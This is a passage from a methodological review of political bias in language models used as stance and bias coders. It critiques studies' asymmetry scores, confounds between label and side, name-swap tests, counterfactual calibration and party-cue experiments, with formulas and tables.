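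All this assumes that the printed scores are right, and some may not be. GPT-3.5's overall scores on SemEval-2016 and Elections-2016 match to two decimals under all four prompts, which looks like a copying error.

### Side and label in the same column

Even if the SemEval-2016 gap is real and the table's headings are correct, the gap may have nothing to do with politics. In that dataset, every left-coded stance is "for" something and every right-coded stance is "against" something, so a coder that assigns "for" too often would produce the same gap. If the headings are reversed, a coder that assigns "against" too often would produce it. Side and label, two of the four sources of unequal error (the others are topic and target), are therefore completely confounded here.

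Topic is partly confounded with side too. Opposition to atheism counts as right-coded, but the preprint's list of left-coded stances doesn't include support for atheism, so the atheism tweets are all right-coded. They are also hard to code. One of the preprint's examples is a short prayer for patience that never mentions atheism. Of the five models shown, three labeled it "for", one "neutral" and one "against". The three "for" labels may reflect the writer's attitude to God. Mistakes like these lower scores on right-coded stances, even though they come from an awkward choice of target.

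Other work makes a label-based explanation plausible. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) measured how much models' recall varies between stance labels on SemEval-2016 and two other datasets. Recall varied more in texts with positive or negative emotion, which suggests that models partly mistake a text's tone for its stance. For example, a tweet that opposes abortion by celebrating newborn babies has a warm tone but the label "against". Recall also varied more on abortion, the feminist movement and Clinton, which are three of the five targets in SemEval-2016, and on Trump, who is a target in Elections-2016. The choice of targets may therefore have made the gaps larger than they would be on other subjects.

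Models can also mistake a writer's style for a sign of political side. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) sorted posts from existing stance datasets by dialect and text complexity. Models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Trump, and simple text with support for marijuana. A model that makes the first association would label many anti-Trump posts in that dialect correctly, but for a bad reason, and would miss pro-Trump posts in it. Its recall on left-coded stances would look good in a dataset where most posts in that dialect oppose Trump.

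To isolate side, a study needs both labels on both sides of each issue. In SemEval-2016, the model would have to code each abortion tweet twice, once toward "legal abortion" and once toward "a ban on abortion". The effect of side is then

side gap = ½ × (left "for" + left "against") − ½ × (right "for" + right "against")

where each term is a recall. For the invented coder in the first section that misses "against", the side gap is zero.

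Elections-2016 comes close to this design because its left-coded stances include praise of Clinton and criticism of Trump, and its right-coded stances include the reverse. A single score for each side depends on that side's mix of praise and criticism, but separate scores for the four groups would allow the calculation above. The tweets would still differ in wording, so a swap test is a cleaner design.

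In BASIL, the side comes from the article's overall political label, so a left-coded article may be for or against its central target. The confounding is therefore less severe than in SemEval-2016, but BASIL is also the smallest of the three datasets and has the smallest gaps.

### Asking the model about bias first

Having the model identify a statement's political slant first, as in the fourth prompt, did not keep the slant from affecting the stance label. The average gap was +0.017 under this prompt, compared with −0.012 under the prompt that named the target and −0.004 under each of the other two.

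Ng and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning about bias made the bias worse seems too strong, because they found no significant difference between any of the prompts. Averages over datasets with opposite gaps are also not very informative. Under the prompt to reason about bias, the average gap was 10 points in BASIL, 23 in SemEval-2016 and 24 in Elections-2016, compared with 10, 22 and 16 under the plain chain-of-thought prompt.

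The preprint also reports that on tweets, the two prompts with reasoning steps gave more unequal results than the two without, but its printed scores do not support this. The preprint gives t = −10.4 for chain-of-thought on Elections-2016, but the eight printed pairs give about −1.6, which is not significant. The preprint gives t = 2.7 for the prompt that named the target on SemEval-2016, but the printed pairs give 8.6.

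Reasoning also improved accuracy less than later summaries suggest. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a study of political bias in Bangla news, cites Ng and colleagues as finding that prompts with reasoning performed best. Chain-of-thought raised the average score on BASIL from 0.41 to 0.49, but it made no difference on SemEval-2016 and lowered the average on Elections-2016 from 0.49 to 0.48. When the model was also asked to reason about bias, the average rose to 0.52 on Elections-2016 but fell to 0.34 on BASIL.

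### Rewording the target

In a further experiment, Ng and colleagues kept the texts the same and changed how the prompt named Clinton or Trump. The scores below are averages over models and datasets.

| How the prompt named the target | Task + context | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Name with the election, as in "Presidential Candidate Donald Trump" | 0.40 | 0.32 |
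| Name with the party, as in "Republican Candidate Donald Trump" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Misspelled name | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Party only, as in "Republican Candidate" | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Surname only | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The two vaguest wordings, party only and surname only, lowered accuracy by only one or two points on average, but in paired comparisons they differed significantly from almost all the others. Some losses within single datasets were larger. On the Elections-2016 tweets about Clinton, with the prompt that named the target, replacing her name with her party lowered the scores of all seven open models, from an average of 0.44 to 0.38. Falcon 40B's score on the tweets about Trump fell from 0.53 with his full name to 0.37 with his surname alone.

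Ambiguity is enough to explain this, because there were many Republican candidates during the primaries and "Clinton" could also mean Bill Clinton. Giving the coder a full name should help.

The row that adds the party to the full name is more relevant to political bias. Accuracy hardly changed there, which is weak evidence that party labels don't affect how models read texts. The evidence is weak because the scores are not split by side. If seeing "Republican" made a model more likely to code tweets as favorable to Trump, it would gain accuracy on tweets that praise him and lose accuracy on tweets that attack him, and the average could stay the same.

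### Later tests by side

No one appears to have repeated the three-dataset comparison on current models. The nearest later test is *BiasLab*, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model newer than any of the eight in that comparison, to label the political bias of news content that crowd workers had also labeled. It found "mirrored asymmetries" between the model and the people, especially in misclassifying subtly right-leaning content. But because the task was rating bias rather than stance toward a fixed target, this result can't show which side's tweets the eight models misclassified more. If people make the same mistakes as the model, comparing the model with their labels will also understate its errors.

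## News articles on five topics: errors whose direction changes

The favored side changed across the three datasets of tweets and news that Ng and colleagues used. Those datasets differed in many ways, so topic was only one possible reason. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Mao and Cambria, compares topics while keeping the source of the texts and the task the same. It had four models label American news articles as left, center or right. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all of which have since had successors.

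### The asymmetry score

Zhang and colleagues sorted each model's errors into rightward ones, such as labeling a left article "right", and leftward ones. Their score is the difference between the two counts, which they then normalized, presumably by dividing by the total:

asymmetry = (rightward errors − leftward errors) / (rightward errors + leftward errors)

The score runs from −1, where every error is leftward, to +1, where every error is rightward. The net lean uses the opposite sign convention, so a positive figure there means left. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

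| Topic | Articles | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | +0.23* | +0.20* | +0.15* | +0.48* |
| Race and racism | 421 | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 1,136 | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.12* | +0.23* |
| LGBT issues | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | +0.27* |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.20 |

At face value, all four models err to the right on elections, and all except GPT err to the left on race. Gemini and GPT err in opposite directions on the same articles about immigration and LGBT issues.

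No score on abortion is significant, partly because there are few articles on the topic. If errors have no direction, the standard error of the score is about 1 / √(number of errors). GPT's score of +0.20 on abortion is larger than Gemini's +0.15 on elections, but only Gemini's is significant.

The score also doesn't measure how much the errors distort the results. Suppose two coders each label 500 left and 500 right articles. One mislabels 30 left articles as right and 10 right articles as left, while the other mislabels 300 and 100. Both score +0.50, but the first coder's offset is −0.04 and the second's is −0.40.

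### A definition that is not symmetric

Under the printed definitions, rightward errors are left or center articles labeled "right", and leftward errors are right articles labeled "left" or "center". The definitions are asymmetric because a right article labeled "center" counts as a leftward error, but a left article labeled "center" isn't counted. A center article labeled "left" isn't counted either.

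According to the paper's methods section, the researchers removed the center articles, and the charts show only left and right ones. Removing them makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a coder treats both sides identically, labeling 30 of each side's 100 articles "center" and 10 as the opposite side. The printed definition gives 10 rightward errors and 40 leftward ones, for a score of −0.60, close to Gemini's −0.61 on race.

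If the definition is only a misprint and the researchers counted errors symmetrically, the table contradicts the text. According to the text, Gemini misclassified left articles more often than any other model and right articles less often. Errors on left articles can only go rightward, so Gemini should have the most rightward score of the four, but it has the most leftward score on every topic. GPT, according to the text, is better at recognizing the left than the right, yet it has the most rightward score on every topic.

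The lopsided definition could explain Gemini's scores, because Gemini often chose "center", but it doesn't easily explain GPT's. A score of +0.48 on elections means 2.8 rightward errors for every leftward one. If GPT was more accurate on left articles, the elections topic would need at least 2.8 times as many left articles as right ones. The full corpus has slightly more right articles than left. A reversed sign in the table would fit the description of both models, and then all four models would err leftward on elections. The paper gives only the total number of articles per topic, so readers can't check this.

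### Counts and rates

If every sign were reversed, the direction of the errors would still change between topics. But those changes could come from the mix of left and right articles in each topic, because the score compares numbers of errors, not error rates. For example, a coder that misreads 20 percent of the articles on each side would make 60 rightward errors and 20 leftward ones on a topic with 300 left and 100 right articles, for a score of +0.50. On a topic with 100 left and 300 right articles, the same coder would score −0.50.

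The significance tests don't rule this out, because they test whether rightward and leftward errors are equally common. With unequal numbers of left and right articles, an even-handed coder would fail them too.

Some of the reversal between elections and race probably comes from the mix of articles. The ratio of rightward to leftward errors falls from elections to race in all four models, by a factor of 3.4 for GPT and between 4.4 and 5.6 for the others. A change in the mix would change every model's ratio by the same factor. The differences between models within a topic are more trustworthy, since every model coded the same articles. On immigration, GPT made 1.6 rightward errors for each leftward one, compared with 0.8 for Gemini.

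Better evidence that topics matter comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, who tested GPT-3.5 on the same corpus and used rates:

index = share of left articles labeled "center" − share of right articles labeled "center"

The number of articles on each side doesn't affect this index on average. Across 108 topics it was mostly positive, so GPT-3.5 usually moved left articles to the center more often than right ones, but on some topics it was clearly negative. Chance accounts for part of the spread, since the index has a standard error of about 6 points for a topic with the average 348 articles. The index also ignores articles that the model placed on the opposite side. Still, the reversal between topics does not seem to come only from using error counts instead of error rates.

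### Labels that follow the outlet

The reference labels come from a corpus of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, which Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) built from the website AllSides in *We Can Detect Your Bias*. In practice, the label mostly records who published the article, since only 1,080 articles (3.11 percent) have a label that differs from their outlet's. Baly and colleagues describe the labels as judgments of individual articles, but AllSides describes its ratings as belonging to a "media outlet or writer".

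Haider and co-authors (2026), writing in *Science Advances*, object that ratings of whole publishers overlook how an outlet's coverage varies across topics. For example, a left-wing newspaper may run a plain report on polling figures. A model that labels the report "center" has arguably read it correctly, but the label is counted as an error because the corpus uses the newspaper's rating. If left outlets publish more such reports about elections and right outlets publish more of them about race, a careful model's "errors" would change direction between the two topics.

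Newer models do not match these labels well either. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models classify 12,000 articles from the corpus, split equally among left, center and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48.0 percent correct and a kappa of 0.22, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5 percent. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. All the commercial models used "center" too often, and all except DeepSeek largely agreed with one another. They may share blind spots, or they may be responding to an article's text while the labels follow its outlet. Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference, not as definitive truth.

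### From errors to ideology

Zhang and colleagues infer each model's ideology from its errors, which assumes that a model is better at recognizing articles that match its own politics. Gemini recognizes right-wing articles best and left-wing ones worst, so they conclude that it is "better aligned ideologically with the right". They place GPT closer to the left because it shows the opposite pattern.

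Lin and colleagues make the opposite assumption. GPT-3.5 labeled right-wing articles correctly far more often than left-wing ones, and it often called left-wing articles "center". They take this as a sign that the model leans left and so classifies left-wing articles as moderate. Kennedy and colleagues similarly attribute a left-wing bias to Llama 3.1 because its labels tended to be to the right of the reference labels. By this logic, Gemini would be the left-leaning model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

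Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that the errors come from political bias and not from a general inability to judge articles. People do sometimes err because of their politics. AllSides warns that liberal raters may call a left-wing outlet "center" because it reflects their own views. But nobody has shown that language models err for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues apply their rule inconsistently. On immigration, all four models did best on left-wing articles and often labeled right-wing ones "left". By the rule they applied to GPT, this would indicate sympathy with the left, but they instead infer "an overall conservative view on the topic".

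To support their reading, Zhang and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which the models summarized 1,018 news events from centrist coverage. Gemini's summaries resembled right-wing coverage more than GPT's did, but only by 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. This difference is too small to show that political sympathies caused the labeling errors, even if it is in the same direction as the errors.

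A simpler explanation is that one side's articles are easier to recognize. In a smaller dataset that Lin and colleagues also used, right-wing articles averaged 794 tokens (words or pieces of words) and left-wing ones 1,111, and the sentences that revealed an article as left-wing usually came late. A model could do better on the shorter, more openly partisan articles whatever its own political leaning. The errors are therefore a reason to distrust the labels, but they don't show which way the model leans.

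### Opposite errors by different models on tweets

*Two Wrongs, No Right* compares models on the same texts and reports the error rates for each label separately, so the mix of texts can't produce the differences. It tested its three small models on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of labeled tweets. With four prompts for each, that makes 72 combinations of model, task and prompt. Its clearest results come from two tasks where the coder looks for a harmful label. These are the error rates under the neutral prompt:

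| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Mistral and Qwen flagged far too many tweets as hate speech, estimating its share at 75.2 and 70.6 percent when the true share was 43.0 percent. Zephyr missed most of the offensive tweets. The direction of error also changed within a model. Mistral and Qwen missed a larger fraction of offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of inoffensive ones, but the reverse was true for hate speech. Although the two tasks sound similar, a check on one would have been a poor guide to the other.

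However, neither task concerns stance. The only stance task is on abortion, where all three models erred in the same direction, toward "none". *Two Wrongs, No Right* therefore shows that coders can err in opposite directions, but not that they did so on stance.

On abortion, the effect of the prompt differed between models. Letting the model reason first raised Mistral's share of "against" labels by 10 points but lowered Qwen's by 3. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share by 7 points and raised Qwen's by 2. With only 280 tweets, the smaller of these shifts could be due to chance.

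*Two Wrongs, No Right* suggests that the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harmful output may have contributed to the differences. But the three models also differ in their base model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this later training.

### Pooling topics

When errors change direction between topics, a single figure for all topics depends on how many texts each topic contributes. Two thirds of the articles in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are about elections. The next table combines their five topic scores in two ways, assuming that each model mislabels the same fraction of articles in every topic.

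| Model | Weighted by number of articles | Equal weight for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Gemini | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| GPT | +0.38 | +0.22 |

Three of the four models look neutral or err rightward under the first weighting and leftward under the second, although no label has changed.

The same thing happens to an estimated lean. Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of left and right answers on both elections and race. On elections, the coder reads 20 percent of the left answers as right and 5 percent of the right answers as left, which gives an offset of −0.15. On race, the two error rates are swapped and the offset is +0.15. If a fraction *w* of the answers concern elections and the rest concern race, then

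pooled offset = *w* × (−0.15) + (1 − *w*) × 0.15 = 0.15 × (1 − 2*w*)

| Share of answers on elections | Estimated lean | True lean |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.09 | 0 |

A researcher who validated this coder on an even mix of the two topics would find that it misreads 12.5 percent of the answers on each side. The errors would look like symmetric noise, and the estimated lean of zero would be correct. Suppose the researcher then uses the coder to track the chatbot over time, and the share of answers about elections falls from 80 percent in an election year to 20 percent a year later. The estimated lean would move 0.18 to the left even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

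## The same sentence with a different political target

People write about different politicians in different words, so if a coder misses more criticism of one candidate than of another, the cause could be the candidate's name or the way that candidate's critics write. A swap test changes only the name in a sentence, so if the label changes consistently, the name is the cause.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 sentences, half for and half against an unnamed politician, and has a coder label them once with a Democrat's name and once with a Republican's. With the Democrat's name, the coder labels 48 "for" and 46 "against". With the Republican's name, it labels 41 "for" and 49 "against". Let the score of a name be the share of "for" labels minus the share of "against" labels, which gives +0.02 for the Democrat and −0.08 for the Republican. Support for the Democrat counts as left and support for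 the Republican as right, so over all 200 texts

offset = ½ × (Democrat's score − Republican's score) = ½ × (0.02 + 0.08) = +0.05

If the coder were equally harsh on both politicians, the offset would be zero.

A researcher can detect unequal treatment this way without reference labels, since the correct label is the same for both names. But the researcher needs reference labels to find out which name gets the wrong label.

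A swap test also can't show how often a coder misreads real texts about each target. Suppose a coder passes the test because it ignores names, but it finds 95 percent of plain criticism and only 60 percent of sarcastic criticism. If 40 percent of the criticism of one politician is sarcastic, compared with 10 percent for another, the coder's recall is 0.81 for the first and 0.915 for the second.

### 1,319 politicians in 450 sentences

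Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, ran a swap test with nearly 25 million predictions. They asked models whether the sentiment toward a named politician was positive, neutral or negative. The 450 sentences came from European news and had reference labels, 150 for each sentiment. Elbouanani and colleagues left out sentences that made sense only for the original person, such as one about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with the Social Democrats, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence.

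They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries into these sentences. The politicians were sorted by party into seven groups from far left to far right and an eighth for broad "big tent" parties. Seven models labeled the resulting sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Each of the 42 combinations of model and language produced 450 × 1,319 = 593,550 predictions.

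To measure how much the names mattered, Elbouanani and colleagues calculated the entropy of each sentence's labels, which is zero when every name gets the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of names that received a given label, and the sum runs over the labels that occur. A model's *inconsistency* in a language is the average of H over all sentences. An invented example with three sentences and ten names shows the calculation:

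| Sentence | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

The inconsistency is (0 + 0.72 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.57. With three labels, the maximum is 1.58.

Entropy doesn't show whether the labels favor one political side. The second sentence has an entropy of 0.72 whether the two neutral labels went to two conservatives or to one politician from each side. Entropy doesn't measure accuracy either, since a coder that labels everything "negative" has an inconsistency of zero. All 42 combinations had some inconsistency. To find its direction, Elbouanani and colleagues compared average sentiment scores across groups of politicians.

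### Which names got worse labels

Overall, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, center-left and center, and more negative labels to those of the right and far right. Elbouanani and colleagues checked the differences with a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, so a few extreme scores, such as Adolf Hitler's average of −0.81, can't account for the result. Joseph Stalin scored −0.34, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. At the positive end, John F. Kennedy scored +0.13 and Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.12.

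There were as many positive sentences as negative ones, so an accurate coder scoring positive as +1 and negative as −1 would average zero for every name. If stance labels shifted by the same amounts, a balanced set of texts, half about Ardern and half about Trump, would have an offset of ½ × (0.12 + 0.23), or about +0.18. Ardern and Trump are two of the more extreme names, so most pairs would have a much smaller offset.

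Most of the models rated the far left below the left, so the ratings do not change steadily from left to right. Mistral-7B also rated the far left below the center-right in four of the six languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the right below the far right in Arabic. Its published test results for English and Chinese are identical in every cell, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Mistral-7B in Chinese and Qwen-7B in Arabic showed no significant gap between the left and the far right. But Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, also showed clear differences in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that it learned these differences from training text translated from English.

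Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B favored the left over the far right more strongly than their smaller versions did. In Arabic, Llama 3-8B didn't rate far-right politicians significantly lower, but Llama 3-70B did. The larger models may be more biased because they contain more information about the politicians named. All seven models are now old, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current coders. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more accurate coder is less sensitive to names.

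The prompt may have contributed to the gap. It contained nine labeled examples, and the only far-right politician in them was Le Pen. Her example described, in fairly neutral wording, candidates trying to win over people who had backed her "discourse", but it was labeled "negative". This could bias a model toward the negative label for far-right names. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar patterns when they changed the answer format, but they don't report whether the patterns hold without the examples.

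Some of the label changes may also be correct. One selected sentence said that someone had recommended closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, with Mussolini as the name to replace. Substituting a democratic politician links that politician to Hitler, which a coder could reasonably read as more damaging.

### Replacing real names with fictional ones

Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the experiment with each politician's name replaced by an invented one, which GPT-4 generated to match the politician's gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the differences between political groups largely disappeared. The invented names with the highest and lowest scores averaged +0.04 and −0.06.

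Women's names still averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. Gender explains very little of the far right's low scores. Men made up about 90 percent of that group and 75 percent of the whole list, a difference that would lower the group's average by only 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. That is a little too specific, because replacing a real name with an invented one removes everything a model knows about the person, including crimes, scandals and fame. Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge known for fighting organized crime, had one of the highest scores, +0.14, and party politics are unlikely to explain it. The distinction matters little for counting stances, though, because a label that depends on a politician's reputation distorts the count whatever the source of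 that reputation.

A researcher could use the same replacement as a correction, by giving each politician an invented name before the coder reads the texts. But this removes context needed to interpret some sentences. "X, that great friend of the unions" is sincere about some politicians and sarcastic about others, and the coder can't distinguish the two without the real name. Social media posts also contain slogans, nicknames and hashtags that identify a politician even after the name is replaced.

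### Sentiment toward a target and stance

Tone and stance can differ, as in a tweet that opposes abortion by celebrating newborn babies. Sentiment toward a named target is closer to stance than general tone is, and in a sentence such as "X is a liar" sentiment and stance agree. But these can differ too. "X won by a landslide" is good news for X, but the writer may be a neutral reporter. "I can't stand X, but X has my vote" expresses both dislike and support.

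Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test stance, which they suggest as a next step. Their experiment is strong evidence that a name alone can change how a coder reads a sentence, but its numbers don't measure stance error.

### Differences between targets in real tweets

An earlier attempt to measure target errors used stance labels but no swaps. For each target, *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* calculated RStd, the standard deviation of a coder's recalls on the stance labels:

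RStd = √[(1/K) × Σ (recall − mean recall)²]

K is the number of labels. A coder with recalls of 0.90 on "for", 0.80 on "neutral" and 0.70 on "against" has an RStd of 0.08, or 8 points. The average over all targets is what the paper calls "target preference bias". These are the results for single targets when the prompt only described the task:

| Dataset | Target | RStd, Llama 2 70B | RStd, GPT-3.5 |
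|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Hillary Clinton | 11.6 | 28.7 |
| SemEval-2016 | Feminist movement | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| SemEval-2016 | Legal abortion | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| SemEval-2016 | Atheism | 15.1 | 5.8 |
| SemEval-2016 | Climate change | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| P-Stance | Donald Trump | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| P-Stance | Bernie Sanders | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| P-Stance | Joe Biden | 2.7 | 0.5 |

P-Stance, a collection of tweets about the three politicians, has only the labels "for" and "against". With two labels, RStd is half the gap between their recalls. Llama 2's recall therefore differed by about 32 points between tweets for and against Trump, but by 5 points on tweets about Biden. For GPT-3.5, the gap was about 22 points on tweets about Trump and 1 point on tweets about Biden. RStd is the same whichever label has the higher recall, so these figures don't show whether the models more often missed tweets for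 Trump or tweets against him.

The large spread on abortion comes from GPT-3.5 alone, since Llama 2 had its smallest SemEval-2016 spread on that target. Climate change had a larger spread than most other targets, but only 26 tweets were against it, so recall on the "against" label has a standard error of up to 10 points. A coder that does badly on every label can also have a small spread. GPT-3.5 had a spread of only 5.8 on atheism, where its macro F1 was 0.28.

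These data don't establish that the model has a political preference, because the tweets about Trump and Biden differ in more than the name. In one example, a tweet defended Trump by calling the attacks on him stupid and hollow. The model labeled it "against" Trump and cited the derogatory words in its explanation. Tone seems to have caused this error, and the model might have made the same mistake if the tweet had defended Biden. A swap test on these tweets could distinguish the effect of tone from a political preference.

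### Counterfactual calibration

Telling the models to ignore their own attitudes toward the target made little difference. GPT-3.5's average spread went from 22.6 to 21.9 on SemEval-2016 and from 5.4 to 5.8 on P-Stance. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller model to correct the labels. Their method starts from tweets with reference labels:

1. The large model labels each tweet and explains its choice, using a prompt with four worked examples.
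2. GPT-3.5 rewrites each tweet with different words and emotions, and rewords the target, while keeping the stance. The reference label stays the same.
3. GPT-3.5 also makes a small change to each tweet that reverses its stance, so the reference label changes.
4. RoBERTa-base, the small model, reads each original or rewritten tweet together with the large model's label and explanation, and learns to predict the reference label.
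5. For a new tweet, the large model supplies a label and an explanation, and RoBERTa-base gives the final label.

The small model learns from the step 2 texts that tone and phrasing shouldn't affect the label, and from the step 3 texts that a small change in meaning can. Because step 2 only rewords the target, the small model is never trained on the same tweet written once about Trump and once about Biden. Three people checked a sample of the rewritten texts and judged that 89 percent of the attempted reversals had followed the instruction.

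The next table compares the large models' own labels, from the prompt with worked examples, with the corrected ones.

| Dataset | Large model | Average RStd before | After | F1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Llama 2 70B | 27.6 | 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| P-Stance | Llama 2 70B | 11.6 | 2.8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

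The spread fell by two fifths to four fifths, and F1 rose in every case. However, the training data included tweets about the same targets. When the researchers left a target out, F1 on SemEval-2016 rose from 0.65 to 0.70 for Llama 2 and from 0.72 to 0.73 for GPT-3.5. Without the rewritten tweets, GPT-3.5's corrected labels scored only 0.61 on left-out targets, below the 0.72 it scored without correction.

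There is less evidence that the method evens out recall on new targets. The paper reports spreads for new targets only on a third dataset, VAST. GPT-3.5's corrected spread there was 7.0, but the uncorrected spread is 8.4 in one table and 18.4 in another. A researcher who wants to use the method on a new politician should therefore collect some labeled texts about that politician first.

### Pronouns, vague descriptions and opposed targets

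*How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, 2026), a conference paper that was not peer-reviewed, tested removing the target's name as well as swapping it. The study used BABE, a dataset of about 3,700 sentences from American news, and had GPT-4o rewrite each sentence in three ways. For example, one sentence called Black Lives Matter a religious cult that sets itself against Christianity. GPT-4o changed the subject to "they" in one version and "the movement" in another, and swapped Black Lives Matter and Christianity in the third. If a sentence had a second target, GPT-4o changed that separately. Four small open models then labeled each version as biased or not, and as left, center or right.

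Maab and colleagues report that, for the largest model, Qwen-14B, a pronoun or a vague description changed the left, center or right label in 24.7 percent of sentences, but changed the label for whether the sentence was biased in only 4.4 percent. They conclude that judgments of bias are fairly stable and judgments of political side are fragile. The conclusion about bias is doubtful because Qwen-14B labeled almost every sentence biased, so that label would seldom change anyway. It found 99 percent of the biased sentences, but its overall accuracy was 57 percent.

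The 24.7 percent is not an error rate either, because a coder that changes its label from "right" to "center" when the name is removed may only be responding to the missing information. "They have lied about the border for years" is probably a right-wing sentence if "they" are Democrats and a left-wing one if "they" are Republicans. The stance toward "they" is negative in both cases, so labels of "for" and "against" would have made the test cleaner.

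When GPT-4o replaced the first target with an opposed one, Llama-8B's accuracy at labeling sentences left, center or right fell from 54.0 to 46.2 percent. But the correct label may change with the target, since calling Christianity a cult has different politics from calling Black Lives Matter one. Maab and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but appear to score the new sentences against the original labels. If so, a coder that correctly changed its label from left to right would be marked wrong. They also combine swaps from Democrats to Republicans with swaps in the other direction, so the results can't show which party a coder favors.

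## The same statement with a different speaker

A coder may also react to the name of the person or party speaking. These reactions are harder to judge than reactions to a target's name, because sensible readers use what they know about a speaker to interpret an unclear sentence.

### Ten people and four party labels

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested this on human coders using 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013. They removed the party names, then gave each statement a randomly chosen party label or none. The parties were the Greens, the center-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the center-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for..."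 or "We Social Democrats stand for..." Ten coders each labeled all 200 statements as positive toward immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

The analysis used an ordered logistic regression, which assumes that every decision depends on a hidden score:

hidden score = effect of party label + effect of statement + effect of coder + random error

Low scores produce the label "negative", high scores "positive" and scores between two cut-offs "neutral". A coefficient of *c* for a party label multiplies the odds of a more positive label by e^*c*. The coefficient was 0.96 for the Greens, which multiplies the odds by 2.6, and −0.75 for the FPÖ, which roughly halves them. For the SPÖ and ÖVP it was almost exactly zero. (In their abstract, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer describe the FPÖ effect the wrong way round, but the coefficients are clear.)

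### Four language models

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which are now old. In each of ten runs, each model labeled all five versions of every statement, producing 1,000 labels. The analysis used the majority label across the ten runs.

The coefficients in the next table come from regressions that account for differences between statements, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the models' labels compared with the version without a party.

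| Party label | Coefficient, people | Coefficient, models | "Positive" labels | "Negative" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +0.96* | +2.37* | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | −0.01 | +1.10* | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| ÖVP | +0.01 | −0.40* | not given | not given |
| FPÖ | −0.75* | −2.93* | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Vallejo Vera and Driggers stress that people reacted only to the parties at the extremes, while the models also reacted to the center-left and center-right ones. The evidence is good for the SPÖ, whose label made all four models more positive. It is weaker for the ÖVP, because GPT-3.5 didn't become more negative with the ÖVP label and the models' combined coefficient is significant only when the regression accounts for differences between statements. The human coefficient also has a standard error of 0.20, so the experiment could have missed an ÖVP effect in people nearly as large as the models'.

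The coefficients' sizes are not directly comparable either, because they measure a label's effect relative to random error. A model that repeats itself almost perfectly has less random error than ten different people, so the same change in labels would give the model a larger coefficient.

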